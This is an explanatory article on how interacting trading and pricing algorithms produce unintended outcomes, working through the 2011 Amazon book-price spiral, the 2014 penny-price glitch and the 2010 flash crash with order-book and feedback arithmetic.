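# Emergent outcomes from interacting trading and pricing algorithms

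## How algorithms set prices, and when an outcome counts as emergent

Trading algorithms are programs that buy and sell on financial markets. Pricing algorithms set or recommend prices for things like books, petrol, hotel rooms and flats. Both usually take other firms' prices as an input, and a growing share of those prices also come from programs.

Trading and pricing programs usually do what their owners intend, but occasionally they jointly produce an outcome that no owner intended. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US markets plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* describes two booksellers whose programs raised the price of a book about fly genetics to $23.7 million. In simulations, separate pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Renters in the United States have sued over RealPage's software,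 which recommends rents to landlords.

An *emergent outcome* is a result that several programs produce together and that none of their designers aimed for, even though each program worked as intended. Deciding whether an episode qualifies requires some knowledge of how the programs work and what a normal price would have been.

### Order books and liquidity

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). An order book is a list of waiting offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks), ranked by price and, at equal prices, usually by time of arrival. A trader can add an offer at a chosen price and wait (a limit order) or trade at once against the best offers on the list (a market order).

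Suppose five bids are waiting for a share, and a trader sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares.

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Shares the order sells |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 200 | 200 |
| $9.99 | 300 | 300 |
| $9.98 | 100 | 100 |
| $9.95 | 300 | 300 |
| $9.90 | 500 | 100 |

The seller receives $9,970, or $9.97 a share on average. The sale has used up the first four bids, and the best one left is $9.90. The next seller faces a price 1% lower, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

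Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. If every bid in the table had been ten times as large, the whole order would have sold at $10.00 and the price would not have moved. *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction* states more generally that a market order shifts the price less when the waiting orders at each price are denser. Gould and colleagues warn that liquidity is hard to define formally, and they borrow three properties from the economist Albert Kyle: a low cost of buying and promptly selling again, a large order needed to move the price, and a quick recovery after a shock that carries no information. A market can have one of these properties without the others. If the best ask in the example were $10.01, a small trader would see a one-cent gap and judge the market excellent, but a large seller would find very little demand beyond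 the first few bids.

Many of the waiting offers come from market makers. The US securities regulator, the SEC, defines a market maker as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a particular stock continuously at a public price (*Market Maker*). The firm earns the gap between its buying and selling prices. It risks holding shares it does not want and trading with people who know more than it does. A market maker who bought at $10.00 in the example, hoping to resell at $10.01, now owns shares for which the best bid is $9.90.

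No firm can absorb such losses without limit. Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues, writing for the LSE Business Review, note that prices can swing wildly without important news once selling pressure exceeds what market makers can bear. They studied a futures market in which no firm was formally required to keep making offers. A program that withdraws its bids as losses mount protects its owner, as it should, but leaves fewer bids for everyone still selling.

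### Repricing rules in online shops

On an online marketplace, each seller posts a price, and the site gives one offer the most prominent place on the product page. Amazon calls this place the Featured Offer, and sellers often call it the Buy Box. A competitive price helps to win it, so many sellers use a repricing bot, software that automatically changes a seller's price in response to rivals' prices.

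Amazon's *Automate pricing* page describes a free tool for sellers. The seller picks a product and a reference price, such as the lowest price on the site, and chooses whether to stay below it, match it or stay above it. Price updates usually take less than 15 minutes. Amazon requires the seller to enter a minimum price but makes the maximum optional, so a seller can easily set no upper limit.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, write the common "undercut the lowest price" rule as a formula:

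*my price now = lowest rival price in the last round − one step*

If the only rival charges $20.00 and the step is ten cents, the bot charges $19.90. If the rival uses the same rule, its bot then charges $19.80, and both prices keep falling until one reaches a floor. The formula includes no forecast of the rival's response. Each bot reacts to the last price it observed, and the repeated cuts happen only because the two bots react to each other.

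Wang and colleagues describe other tools that cut the price when sales slow, or raise it at a set time of day. One product surveyed in *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) lets a seller stay €5 above the cheapest competitor as long as the price covers cost plus a margin. Some bots undercut competitors step by step, then jump back to a high price at regular intervals and start again.

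### Fixed rules, learning algorithms and language models

All of the bots just described follow fixed rules. A rule can use a lot of data and have many branches, but anyone who knows the rule and the inputs can work out the price in advance.

The owner of a learning algorithm specifies a goal, such as profit, and a method of learning. The program then tries prices, records what each one earned and shifts towards those that did well. The OECD background note *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) describes this family of methods, reinforcement learning, as trial and error. Q-learning, the version economists have studied most, keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Nobody writes the resulting pricing rule, and the owner may not be able to predict it.

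Learning to set prices by trial and error is slow. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran several standard learning algorithms against one another in a simulated market. Those that learned only from their own profits typically needed between 100,000 and 10 million pricing rounds to settle. A shop that changed its prices every 15 minutes would take just under three years to complete 100,000 rounds.

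Language models remove much of that wait. A pricing agent is an AI system, here usually a language model, that chooses prices itself to pursue a business goal its owner states in ordinary words. The model reads a record of past prices and profits, sometimes along with its own notes from earlier rounds, and replies with a price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that such a model needs no costly training on the particular market. Bichler and colleagues add that a standard learner adjusts through a fixed statistical formula, whereas a language model can base its price on a guess, put in words, about how the rival will react.

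Some systems combine these types. In an experiment reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), language models filled in the same kind of repricing dashboard that human sellers use. Each model chose a rule, which then ran unattended for 50 rounds.

Hillenbrand and colleagues report that fixed rules still dominate online selling by a wide margin. Much of the research, however, concerns learning algorithms in simulations. It is harder to establish how much of the economy uses any of these programs. Calzolari and Hanspach counted 185 repricing products from 130 firms, some costing only a few dozen euros a month, but they relied on the vendors' descriptions and could not inspect the software. The OECD's review of surveys from 2015 to 2021 found that a substantial minority of firms tracked rivals' prices with software, but only a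 small proportion of those firms let a program change their own prices automatically. The OECD considers the surveys too sparse for general conclusions, and they predate language-model agents.

### Competitive, monopoly and supracompetitive prices

To call a price too high, one needs something to compare it with. Pindyck (2009), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory*, gives a small example with two firms whose products are similar but not identical. Firm 1 sells

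Q₁ = 12 − 2P₁ + P₂

units, where P₁ is its own price and P₂ its rival's. It loses two sales for every dollar it adds to its own price and gains one for every dollar the rival adds. Firm 2 faces the mirror image. Each firm has a fixed cost of $20. Marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, is zero.

Firm 1's profit is therefore P₁ × (12 − 2P₁ + P₂) − 20. If it takes the rival's price as given, its best choice is P₁ = 3 + P₂/4. The same holds for Firm 2 with the prices swapped, and both conditions hold only when both firms charge $4. This is the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price, here $6, maximises the sellers' combined profit.

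| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $4.00 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| $6.00 | $6.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| $4.50 | $6.00 | $20.50 | $7.00 |

Both firms earn more at $6 than at $4. But if Firm 2 charges $6, Firm 1 earns even more by dropping to $4.50, which leaves Firm 2 with $7. The monopoly price is therefore not stable in a single round, and most of the puzzles about pricing algorithms concern what might sustain it over many rounds.

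A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive price, regardless of the cause. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) uses the term in much the same way. If both of Pindyck's firms charged $5, each would earn $15, and the price would be supracompetitive whether the firms had signed a secret contract, feared each other's retaliation, or misjudged demand.

The competitive price can differ from marginal cost. In Pindyck's market they are $4 apart, because each firm has some customers who prefer its product and will pay more for it. The two are normally equal when the products are identical and every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, as in the market Bichler and colleagues mainly study. Even then, the competitive price can depend on which prices are allowed. Hillenbrand and colleagues set marginal cost at 0 but allowed only whole-number prices from 2 to 10, so their competitive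 price is 2 and their monopoly price is 10.

Some markets have more than one competitive price. CORE Econ's *Markets with few firms* describes a beach where one firm rents out windsurfing boards and another rents out kiteboards, each choosing between €36 and €20 a day. When 22 of the 60 customers are loyal to their favourite sport, neither firm gains by changing its price alone, whether both charge €36 or both charge €20. With 26 loyal customers, this is true only when both charge €36, so €36 counts as the competitive price even though customers would surely consider it high. Researchers know the demand equation in a simulation but have to estimate it in a real market, so a finding of supracompetitive prices in a real market rests on more assumptions.

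### Three tests for an emergent outcome

Gould and colleagues describe an order book as a complex system, in which large-scale patterns emerge from the local interactions of many traders. That conveys the idea but does not sort cases. An outcome counts as emergent if it passes three tests:

1. Each program did what its owner wanted it to do.
2. Nobody aimed at the joint result.
3. The result depended on how the programs responded to one another.

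"What its owner wanted" has to mean the task the owner gave the program, because if it covered every consequence, no surprising outcome could pass the test. The program that listed a book about flies at $23.7 million kept its price a certain percentage above a rival's, as the seller wanted, even though no bookseller wanted to ask that much. One can check whether an outcome depends on the programs' responses to each other by imagining that one program runs while all other prices stay fixed. Under that condition, each bookseller's program would have set one unremarkable price and stopped.

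By this thought experiment, a bad price caused by a bug in one program is not emergent, because it appears whatever the rivals do. Real incidents can be hard to classify. In December 2014, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Pricing Automation Is Impacting E-Commerce*, repricing software that set items slightly below competitors' prices drove some of them down to one cent on Amazon, and some sellers lost their entire stock within the hour. This was a malfunction if the software would have posted one cent against any rival, but emergent if several sellers' undercutting rules pushed one another's prices down. The article attributes the incident to an undercutting rule that nobody was watching, which is compatible with both explanations.

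A company can deliberately exploit rivals' pricing programs even when those programs work as intended. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it used a secret algorithm to find products whose prices rivals tended to match, raised those prices, and kept the increases once the rivals had followed. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that Amazon rejects the allegations and that the case is still open. If the allegations are true, the rivals' programs worked correctly and the higher prices depended on their responses, but the outcome was not emergent, because Amazon aimed for it.

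Sometimes people choose the joint result before any program runs, and the software only carries it out. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes a 2016 British decision against two sellers of posters and frames, Trod and GBE. They had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK marketplace and used repricing software to keep to the agreement. In a similar American case, the sellers wrote code that set prices in line with their agreement.

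Intent is harder to judge when sellers use shared pricing software. Hillenbrand and colleagues point out that a marketplace that earns commission on sales has a reason to steer sellers towards less aggressive pricing rules, and that an independent software provider may want to keep its clients out of a price war. Each seller might then choose a rule for ordinary reasons while the provider hopes for higher prices overall. Knowing the sellers' intentions would therefore not be enough to tell whether anyone aimed at the result. The RealPage litigation depends partly on questions like this.

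Emergent outcomes need not be harmful, or even unusual. Pindyck's two firms choose separately and end up at $4, though neither aims at that price and both would prefer $6. When two bots undercut each other down to their minimum prices, the outcome passes all three tests and benefits shoppers. The following sections apply the tests to each case, and some of the best-known cases may fail them.

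## Price spirals between repricing bots

A price spiral is a series of price changes in one direction, in which each seller's program reacts to the other's latest change. Two bots that each undercut the other by ten cents produce a downward spiral. The best-known upward spiral took place on Amazon in April 2011 and involved *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence.

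### Two sellers and a book about flies

Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, learned of the listing when a member of his laboratory tried to buy an extra copy of the book, which was out of print. Eisen's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) reported that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 shipping. The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

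Eisen suspected a joke at first, but both sellers, profnath and bordeebook, had thousands of customer ratings. When he reloaded the page the next day, each was asking nearly $2.8 million. By that evening bordeebook's price had reached $3,536,675.57. Eisen kept watching and worked out both rules:

*profnath's price = 0.9983 × bordeebook's price*

*bordeebook's price = 1.270589 × profnath's price*

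Profnath's price changed once a day, and bordeebook's followed some hours later. Adam Goucher, a contributor to a mathematics mailing list, checked Eisen's published figures and found that the two ratios varied by only about one part in a million, which would be unlikely if people were entering the prices by hand.

Eisen presumed that profnath owned a copy and wanted it to be the cheapest new one by a tiny margin, such as $9.98 against $10.00. Bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, because a seller who always charges more than the competition should rarely sell anything. Some buyers might pay extra for a seller with a long record of good ratings, but Eisen thought it risky to rely on this with an unsold book in stock.

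He preferred the explanation that bordeebook did not have the book. In this account, the seller had seen profnath's listing, posted its own, and hoped that its ratings would attract an order. It would then have to buy a copy elsewhere, so it needed to charge well above that copy's price.

Other sellers seem to have listed books they did not have. GOOD's *What do you call a thriving marketplace of robots buying nonexistent books* describes resellers who offered probably nonexistent "used" copies of a print-on-demand book. Another possible explanation comes from the bookseller Dan Gregory, who writes in *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (2011) that some dealers deliberately price above everyone else to suggest that their copy is better. Neither seller in the spiral responded to CNN's request for comment (*A Flash Crash On Amazon?*, 2011), so bordeebook's motive remains unconfirmed. Either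 motive would lead a seller to multiply its rival's price by more than 1, which is all the spiral required of bordeebook.

### The arithmetic of the spiral

Call one update by profnath followed by one update by bordeebook a round. Over a round, bordeebook's price changes by a factor of

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price therefore rises about 27% a round and doubles roughly every three rounds. After *n* rounds from the first observed price, it is $2,198,177.95 × 1.2684ⁿ.

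| Rounds | Bordeebook's price by the formula | Price on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,198,178 | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,788,233 | nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

The peak was 10.78 times the starting price. At a growth factor of 1.2684 per round, that takes ln(10.78) / ln(1.2684) = 10.0 rounds. According to CNN, Eisen watched for ten days, from 8 to 18 April. The formula is off by about $41 at the final price, which rounding in the multipliers can explain.

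The same formula can also be used to estimate when the spiral began. If both rules had started when bordeebook's copy cost $135, the price would have taken 41 rounds to reach the first one Eisen saw. At one round a day, the spiral would have run for about six weeks before anyone remarked on it.

### When linked prices explode, collapse or settle

When two sellers each set their price at a fixed multiple of the other's, the outcome depends on the product of the two multiples. Prices grow without limit if the product is above 1, fall towards zero until they reach a floor if it is below 1, and stay where they are if it is exactly 1. Profnath undercut bordeebook by only 0.17%, which could not offset bordeebook's 27% markup, so the two rules together drove prices up. Prices would have fallen only if profnath had undercut bordeebook by more than 21.3% (1 − 1/1.270589).

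Fixed amounts of money change the result. Suppose the first seller charges *a* times the second seller's price plus *c* dollars, and the second charges *m* times the first seller's price plus *d* dollars. If *am* is below 1, the second seller's price settles at

(*mc* + *d*) / (1 − *am*)

provided that this is above any floor. Had bordeebook added a flat $30 instead of 27%, its price would eventually have settled at $30 / 0.0017, or about $17,650. That is still absurd for a textbook, but the climb would have been very slow. Starting from $134.97, the price would have reached only about $430 after ten rounds. When two bots undercut each other by ten cents, both multipliers are 1 and both fixed amounts are negative, so prices fall in equal steps until a floor stops them.

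A price limit in either program is enough to stop an upward spiral. If bordeebook had set a maximum of $200, its price would have stopped there and profnath's would have stopped at $199.66. Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold pricing software to Amazon sellers, told CNN that leaving out such limits was "a very basic mistake".

A third seller can also stop a price spiral. If someone had listed a new copy at a fixed $20 and profnath's program had followed the cheapest rival, profnath would have charged $19.97 and bordeebook, still following profnath, $25.37. Both prices would then have stayed there. Upward spirals therefore require a product with very few sellers, such as an out-of-print book with two new copies on offer. Profnath's program evidently ignored the 15 used copies, since undercutting them would have meant charging less than $35.54.

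### After the reset

On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's price. Eisen took this to mean that somebody had finally noticed the price spiral.

A reset changes the starting price but not the multipliers. If the sellers had kept the same rules, bordeebook's price would have climbed from $134.97 back to its peak in 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

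The price rose again. Anderson found the book at $237.19 on 23 April, and on 25 April CNN reported a price of $976.98 and Eisen's view that it was escalating once more. Under the old rules, with one round of updates a day, bordeebook's copy would have been about $349 on 23 April and $562 on 25 April. The first observed price was lower than predicted and the second was higher, so somebody may have changed a rule or set a price by hand, or the programs may have been updating at a different pace.

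By the time Adweek covered the story, profnath no longer had the book in stock, and bordeebook was still asking $976.98. The loop ended because bordeebook's program no longer had profnath's price to follow.

### Books and other goods for a penny

Gregory writes that most book prices take "a rapid race to the bottom" and only occasionally jump to a peak. In 2015 hundreds of thousands of used books on Amazon cost one cent, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Mad Genius Club's *A new competitor for readers dollars used books* (2015). One was Jennifer Egan's *A Visit From the Goon Squad*, which cost $18.82 as a new hardcover. Book Riot explains that the sellers' programs each aim to be the cheapest listing on Amazon, so the price falls as far as it can without any company choosing one cent. Gregory explains that the sellers make their profit on shipping.

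The penny prices on Amazon's UK site in December 2014 look similar but had a different cause. RepricerExpress, a company in Derry, sold software that kept its clients' prices competitive. Between 7 and 8 pm on Friday 12 December, thousands of its clients' items went on sale for as little as 1p. Martin Le Corre, a toy seller, told The Guardian (*Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas*) that a competitor phoned to ask whether he knew all his listings were priced at a penny. By the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders. Channel 4 News reported in *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) that the games retailer Go2Games had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for £146.59.

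The evidence points to a bug in this one program, not a price war between bots. RepricerExpress's chief executive wrote in a statement published by ChannelX (2014) that a software problem had sent incorrect prices to Amazon. This account is more credible because a company facing angry clients had reason to blame the market instead. According to Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?*, the software was also supposed never to go below the minimum price each seller had set, so a price war between working bots would have stopped at those minimums.

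The speed of the fall is further evidence of a software failure. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) notes that Amazon's documentation at around that time allowed sellers to change a price only every 20 minutes. Two sellers taking turns could therefore make about six cuts in an hour. Each cut would have had to remove more than three quarters of the price to bring a £100 item down to 1p in that time, and ordinary undercutting rules take off pennies. RepricerExpress was still looking for the exact cause two days later, so rivals' prices may have played some part, but a failure in its software is enough to explain the main facts.

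A bug in a repricing bot can look like a price war to rival sellers. In April 2018 the repricing company Informed Repricer found that its clients' prices kept falling even when the clients already held the Buy Box. Its report, *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018), traced the fault to a small code change that left the client's seller ID blank. The program could not detect that its own client had won the Buy Box, so it kept cutting the price until it reached the client's minimum. The fault affected about 200 users, and the company's engineers released two patches that failed before they found the cause.

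### How common repricing bots are

Chen, Mislove and Wilson made the first detailed estimate of bot use on Amazon. They recorded the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes, over about three months in late 2014 and six weeks in 2015. Since they could not see which sellers used software, they counted a seller as a likely bot user if its price changed at least 20 times and moved closely in step with the lowest price, the second-lowest price or Amazon's own price.

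By this measure, 543 sellers probably used bots. They made up 2.4% of all sellers in the data, but 38% of those who had changed the price of any one product at least 20 times. They were active on 513 of the products, or 31%. The count depends heavily on the cut-off, and requiring only ten price changes raises it to 918. The data cover only new copies of popular products, which attract more sellers than most products do.

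Calzolari and Hanspach cite this study as showing that bots set roughly 30% of prices on Amazon's US marketplace. The closest figure in the study is 31%, the share of products with at least one seller who likely used a bot. This is a much weaker finding, because most of the other sellers of those products may have set their prices by hand.

Repricing has since become easier. The Amazon price-matching tool that Chen and colleagues described in 2016 adjusted a price only once. Amazon's current tool keeps adjusting prices, and Hillenbrand and colleagues note that it is open to every seller with a Professional account. Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao estimate that around a third of Amazon sellers now use pricing algorithms, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Their data, described in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), come from searches for 2,382 popular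 keywords, repeated every three hours between April 2024 and April 2025. The earlier estimate of 2.4% came from a different sample, so the difference between the two does not measure growth.

Rules like bordeebook's are not rare either. Chen and colleagues found that most bots following the lowest price stayed within a dollar of it, but a number of those following Amazon's price charged 15–30% more. They suggest these sellers were passing on Amazon's commission, which is about 15% for most products. Amazon itself sometimes charged slightly more than the cheapest seller. Markup and undercutting rules are therefore used on the same ordinary products, but spirals stay rare where enough other sellers keep the price down.

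### Easy to see, usually cheap

The fly book passes all three tests for an emergent outcome, since both rules worked as written and only their reaction to each other produced a price that neither seller wanted. The sellers chose rules without price limits, and such a rule would have done no harm against a rival with a fixed price, so the missing limit is arguably not a malfunction. The penny books also pass. RepricerExpress fails the first test, because its software set prices below the minimums that its clients had chosen.

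A very high price alone is weak evidence of a spiral. Morris (2020), in *What causes crazy-high prices on Wayfair and Amazon?*, lists more ordinary explanations. Some sellers put an absurd price on an out-of-stock item because this is quicker than removing the listing, and some shops display an expensive model to make a cheaper one look reasonable. Some goods, like industrial cabinets, really are expensive. Eisen could rule these explanations out because he saw the price change repeatedly by the same ratios.

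A runaway spiral is easy to spot because the prices are public and soon become ridiculous. A website can also check for spirals automatically. Amazon now flags offers far above recent prices, according to a rule quoted in the seller forum thread *Fix Price Alerts*. An upward spiral also costs little, because buyers go elsewhere. The two booksellers lost at most one sale, and readers could still buy a used copy for $35.54.

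Downward spirals can cost sellers more than upward ones because low prices attract buyers. A seller loses the difference between the usual price and the floor on every item sold before someone steps in, so a sensible minimum price keeps the loss small. After the RepricerExpress fault, in which minimum prices failed, the owner of one fancy-dress business told The Guardian that she had lost about £20,000 overnight, partly because Amazon's warehouses kept sending out the orders after she had asked for them to be cancelled.

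Linked rules can also settle at prices that look normal to a shopper comparing the offers. If one seller charges 90% of a rival's price, and the rival charges $4 more than the first seller, they end up at $36 and $40, whether the item cost them $5 or $30.

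## Liquidity cascades and the flash crash of 2010

Prices on an exchange usually fall because people are trading, unlike the price of the fly book, which could climb for weeks without anyone buying a copy. Each sale uses up bids that the next seller would have needed. In a *liquidity cascade*, selling raises trading volume or measures of risk, other programs respond by selling too or withdrawing their bids, and the next sale lowers the price more because fewer bids remain.

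Suppose the best bid for a share is for 400 shares at $9.90, followed by 500 at $9.80 and 500 at $9.60. The fall to $9.90 has just set off a stop-loss order (an instruction to sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level) for 500 shares. If every bid stays in place, the order takes 400 shares at $9.90 and 100 at $9.80, leaving a best bid of $9.80. But the $9.90 bid may belong to a market maker whose program cancels it before the order arrives, to limit the firm's losses. The order then takes all 500 shares at $9.80, and the best bid falls to $9.60, a drop of 30 cents instead of 10.

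The size of the whole cascade depends on how strongly programs react. Suppose each fall of 1% makes them sell or withdraw enough to push the price down by a further *g* per cent. An initial fall of 1% then grows to

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*) per cent

as long as *g* is below 1. The total is 2% when *g* is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0.9. Thin bids raise *g*, because each forced sale moves the price further. If *g* reaches 1, the fall continues until the price is low enough to attract new buyers or the exchange stops trading.

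A price that falls quickly because of bad news tends to stay down, whereas one that falls in a cascade tends to recover once patient buyers arrive, because the asset's underlying value hasn't changed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, draw on a model by Huang and Wang to explain why those buyers can arrive late. Staying in the market all day costs market makers money, so they keep too little capacity for risk to absorb a sudden large sale. Other buyers step in only after the price has dropped enough to compensate them for the risk.

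### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

Most later research starts from a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). They released it on 30 September 2010, after preliminary findings in May, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. Much of the report concerns the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index. Many of the contract's busiest traders were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and end the day with almost no inventory.

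Share prices had been falling all day on news of Europe's debt crisis. SEC and CFTC staff found that by 2:30 pm the value of waiting bids for the E-mini had dropped by more than half since the morning.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, as the price falls faster and faster |
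| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell contracts they bought earlier, and the E-mini loses about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of bids remain, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
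| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

The press later identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which wanted to protect its large portfolio of shares against further falls. Its program was set to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price and no minimum time. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the staff report, an earlier sale of similar size had taken the firm more than five hours because it used several methods and took price and time into account.

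The traders who normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers could not hold that much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that on 6 May and the three days before, high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. High-frequency traders bought in the first minutes of the fall and then started to sell. By 2:45:13 they were passing contracts back and forth so quickly that the regulators compared it to a game of hot potato. They traded about 135 contracts for every one they kept.

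A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, triggered the five-second pause. The safeguard was designed to stop a chain of automatic orders from moving the price more than six index points when too few offers are waiting. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. By then, the remaining bids could absorb less than half a minute of the fund group's selling at its average pace so far.

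The selling reached the stock market through arbitrageurs, who buy in one market and sell nearly the same thing in another at a higher price. They bought cheap E-minis and sold individual shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Many market makers in shares had programs that stopped trading after unusually large price moves, and some of these firms withdrew altogether. Customers' stop-loss orders continued to trigger sales. When no serious bids were left, these orders traded against stub quotes, which are placeholders set at prices where nobody expects to trade.

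One stock that opened above $40 traded at a penny and closed above $40 again, according to testimony by the SEC's chair. Procter & Gamble fell about 36% and 3M about 18%. A few prices rose instead, and the finance professor James Angel told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee of a Sotheby's trade at $100,000 a share. At its low the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close, but it ended the day down 3.2%.

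The exchanges later cancelled trades made at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 therefore got it back, while one who had sold at $17 bore the loss.

### How a volume-linked seller speeds up

The fund group's program was set to sell 9% of the volume, so it would slow down in a quiet market and speed up in a busy one, where its sales should move the price less. This rule is cautious if high volume means that many people want to buy, but programs trading among themselves also create volume.

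Suppose the rest of the market trades 6,000 contracts a minute, close to the E-mini's average over the previous three days. The program starts by selling 9% of that, or 540 contracts. Suppose also that short-term traders resell each of those contracts nine times before it reaches a buyer who wants to keep it. Each contract the program sells then adds ten to the volume, which raises the program's next target.

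| Minute | Program sells | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 11,400 |
| 2 | 1,026 | 16,260 |
| 3 | 1,463 | 20,634 |
| 4 | 1,857 | 24,571 |

By the fourth minute the program is selling more than three times as fast, although no new buyer has appeared. If short-term traders resell each contract *k* times, its pace eventually settles at

540 / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + *k*))

contracts a minute. Without any reselling this is 593. It is 1,459 with six resales and 5,400 with nine. At eleven resales the formula no longer gives a sensible answer, because each contract sold raises the next target by more than one contract, and the pace grows without limit. As with the booksellers' multipliers, each rule is harmless alone and the product of the two decides what happens.

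The real feedback was messier because volume also rose for other reasons, but Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, concludes that hot-potato trading made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. The program's actual pace supports this. At the average volume of the previous three days, selling 9% of volume would have meant about 530 contracts a minute, and the sale would have taken well over two hours.

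### Was one order large enough?

Arguments about the crash often confuse what started it with what made it so large. A *trigger* is the event that sets off a fall at a particular moment. *Fragility* is a condition of the market, such as thin bids, that lets an ordinary shock produce an unusually large fall. Either counts as a cause if the crash would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without it.

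The staff report treats the sale as the trigger and the shortage of bids as what made the market fragile. CFTC commissioner Chilton emphasized the fragility in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), writing that "there was no one culprit". In his account, sellers were already struggling to find buyers when the large order arrived.

CME Group (2010), the company that owns the exchange, disputed the importance of the order the day after the report appeared. It said the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume. It also said the fund group made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest 3½ minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME had a commercial interest in defending its own market, but its figures still need to be addressed.

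The 5% share is a weaker guide to the seller's influence than it appears. A program that sets its sales by the previous minute's volume falls behind whenever trading surges. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new. Share of volume is also a poor measure of influence when so much of that volume consists of the same contracts changing hands several times.

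Net selling is a better measure of the order's importance. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the larger accounts that built up lasting positions into fundamental buyers and fundamental sellers. During the fall, the sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought. The fund group's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the same period, roughly the entire imbalance. Prices might still have fallen without the program, because some of the buyers came only when prices dropped, but its size makes the order hard to dismiss as insignificant.

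CME's point about timing is harder to answer. By the staff report's own figures, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell after the pause, and it sold them in perhaps six or seven minutes. It must therefore have sold at more than twice its earlier pace while the price was rising. This suggests that fast selling pushed the price down only while bids were scarce.

*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) estimates how far a sale of this size should have moved the price. A conventional rule of thumb, that selling 1% of a market's total value lowers prices by 1%, predicts a fall of 0.03%. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula uses the size of the sale and the market's normal volume and volatility. They calibrated it on about 400,000 orders in US shares and adjusted for the much faster pace of trading in index futures.

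| Sale | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Société Générale, January 2008 | 10.79% | 9.44% |
| George Soros, October 1987 | 6.27% | 22% |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | 0.61% | 5.12% |

Société Générale, a French bank unwinding a rogue trader's positions, sold far more than the fund group, and the formula's estimate is close to the actual price drop. The formula greatly underestimates the drops in the other two sales, after which prices recovered within minutes. It doesn't account for the speed of selling or the fragility of the market, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that selling so quickly made the temporary drop larger.

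By their estimate, the size of the order explains about an eighth of the fall in 2010. If feedback between traders produced all the rest, *g* in the cascade formula would have been about 0.88. That is an upper limit, because with so few bids in the market, the order would have moved the price further than usual even without feedback.

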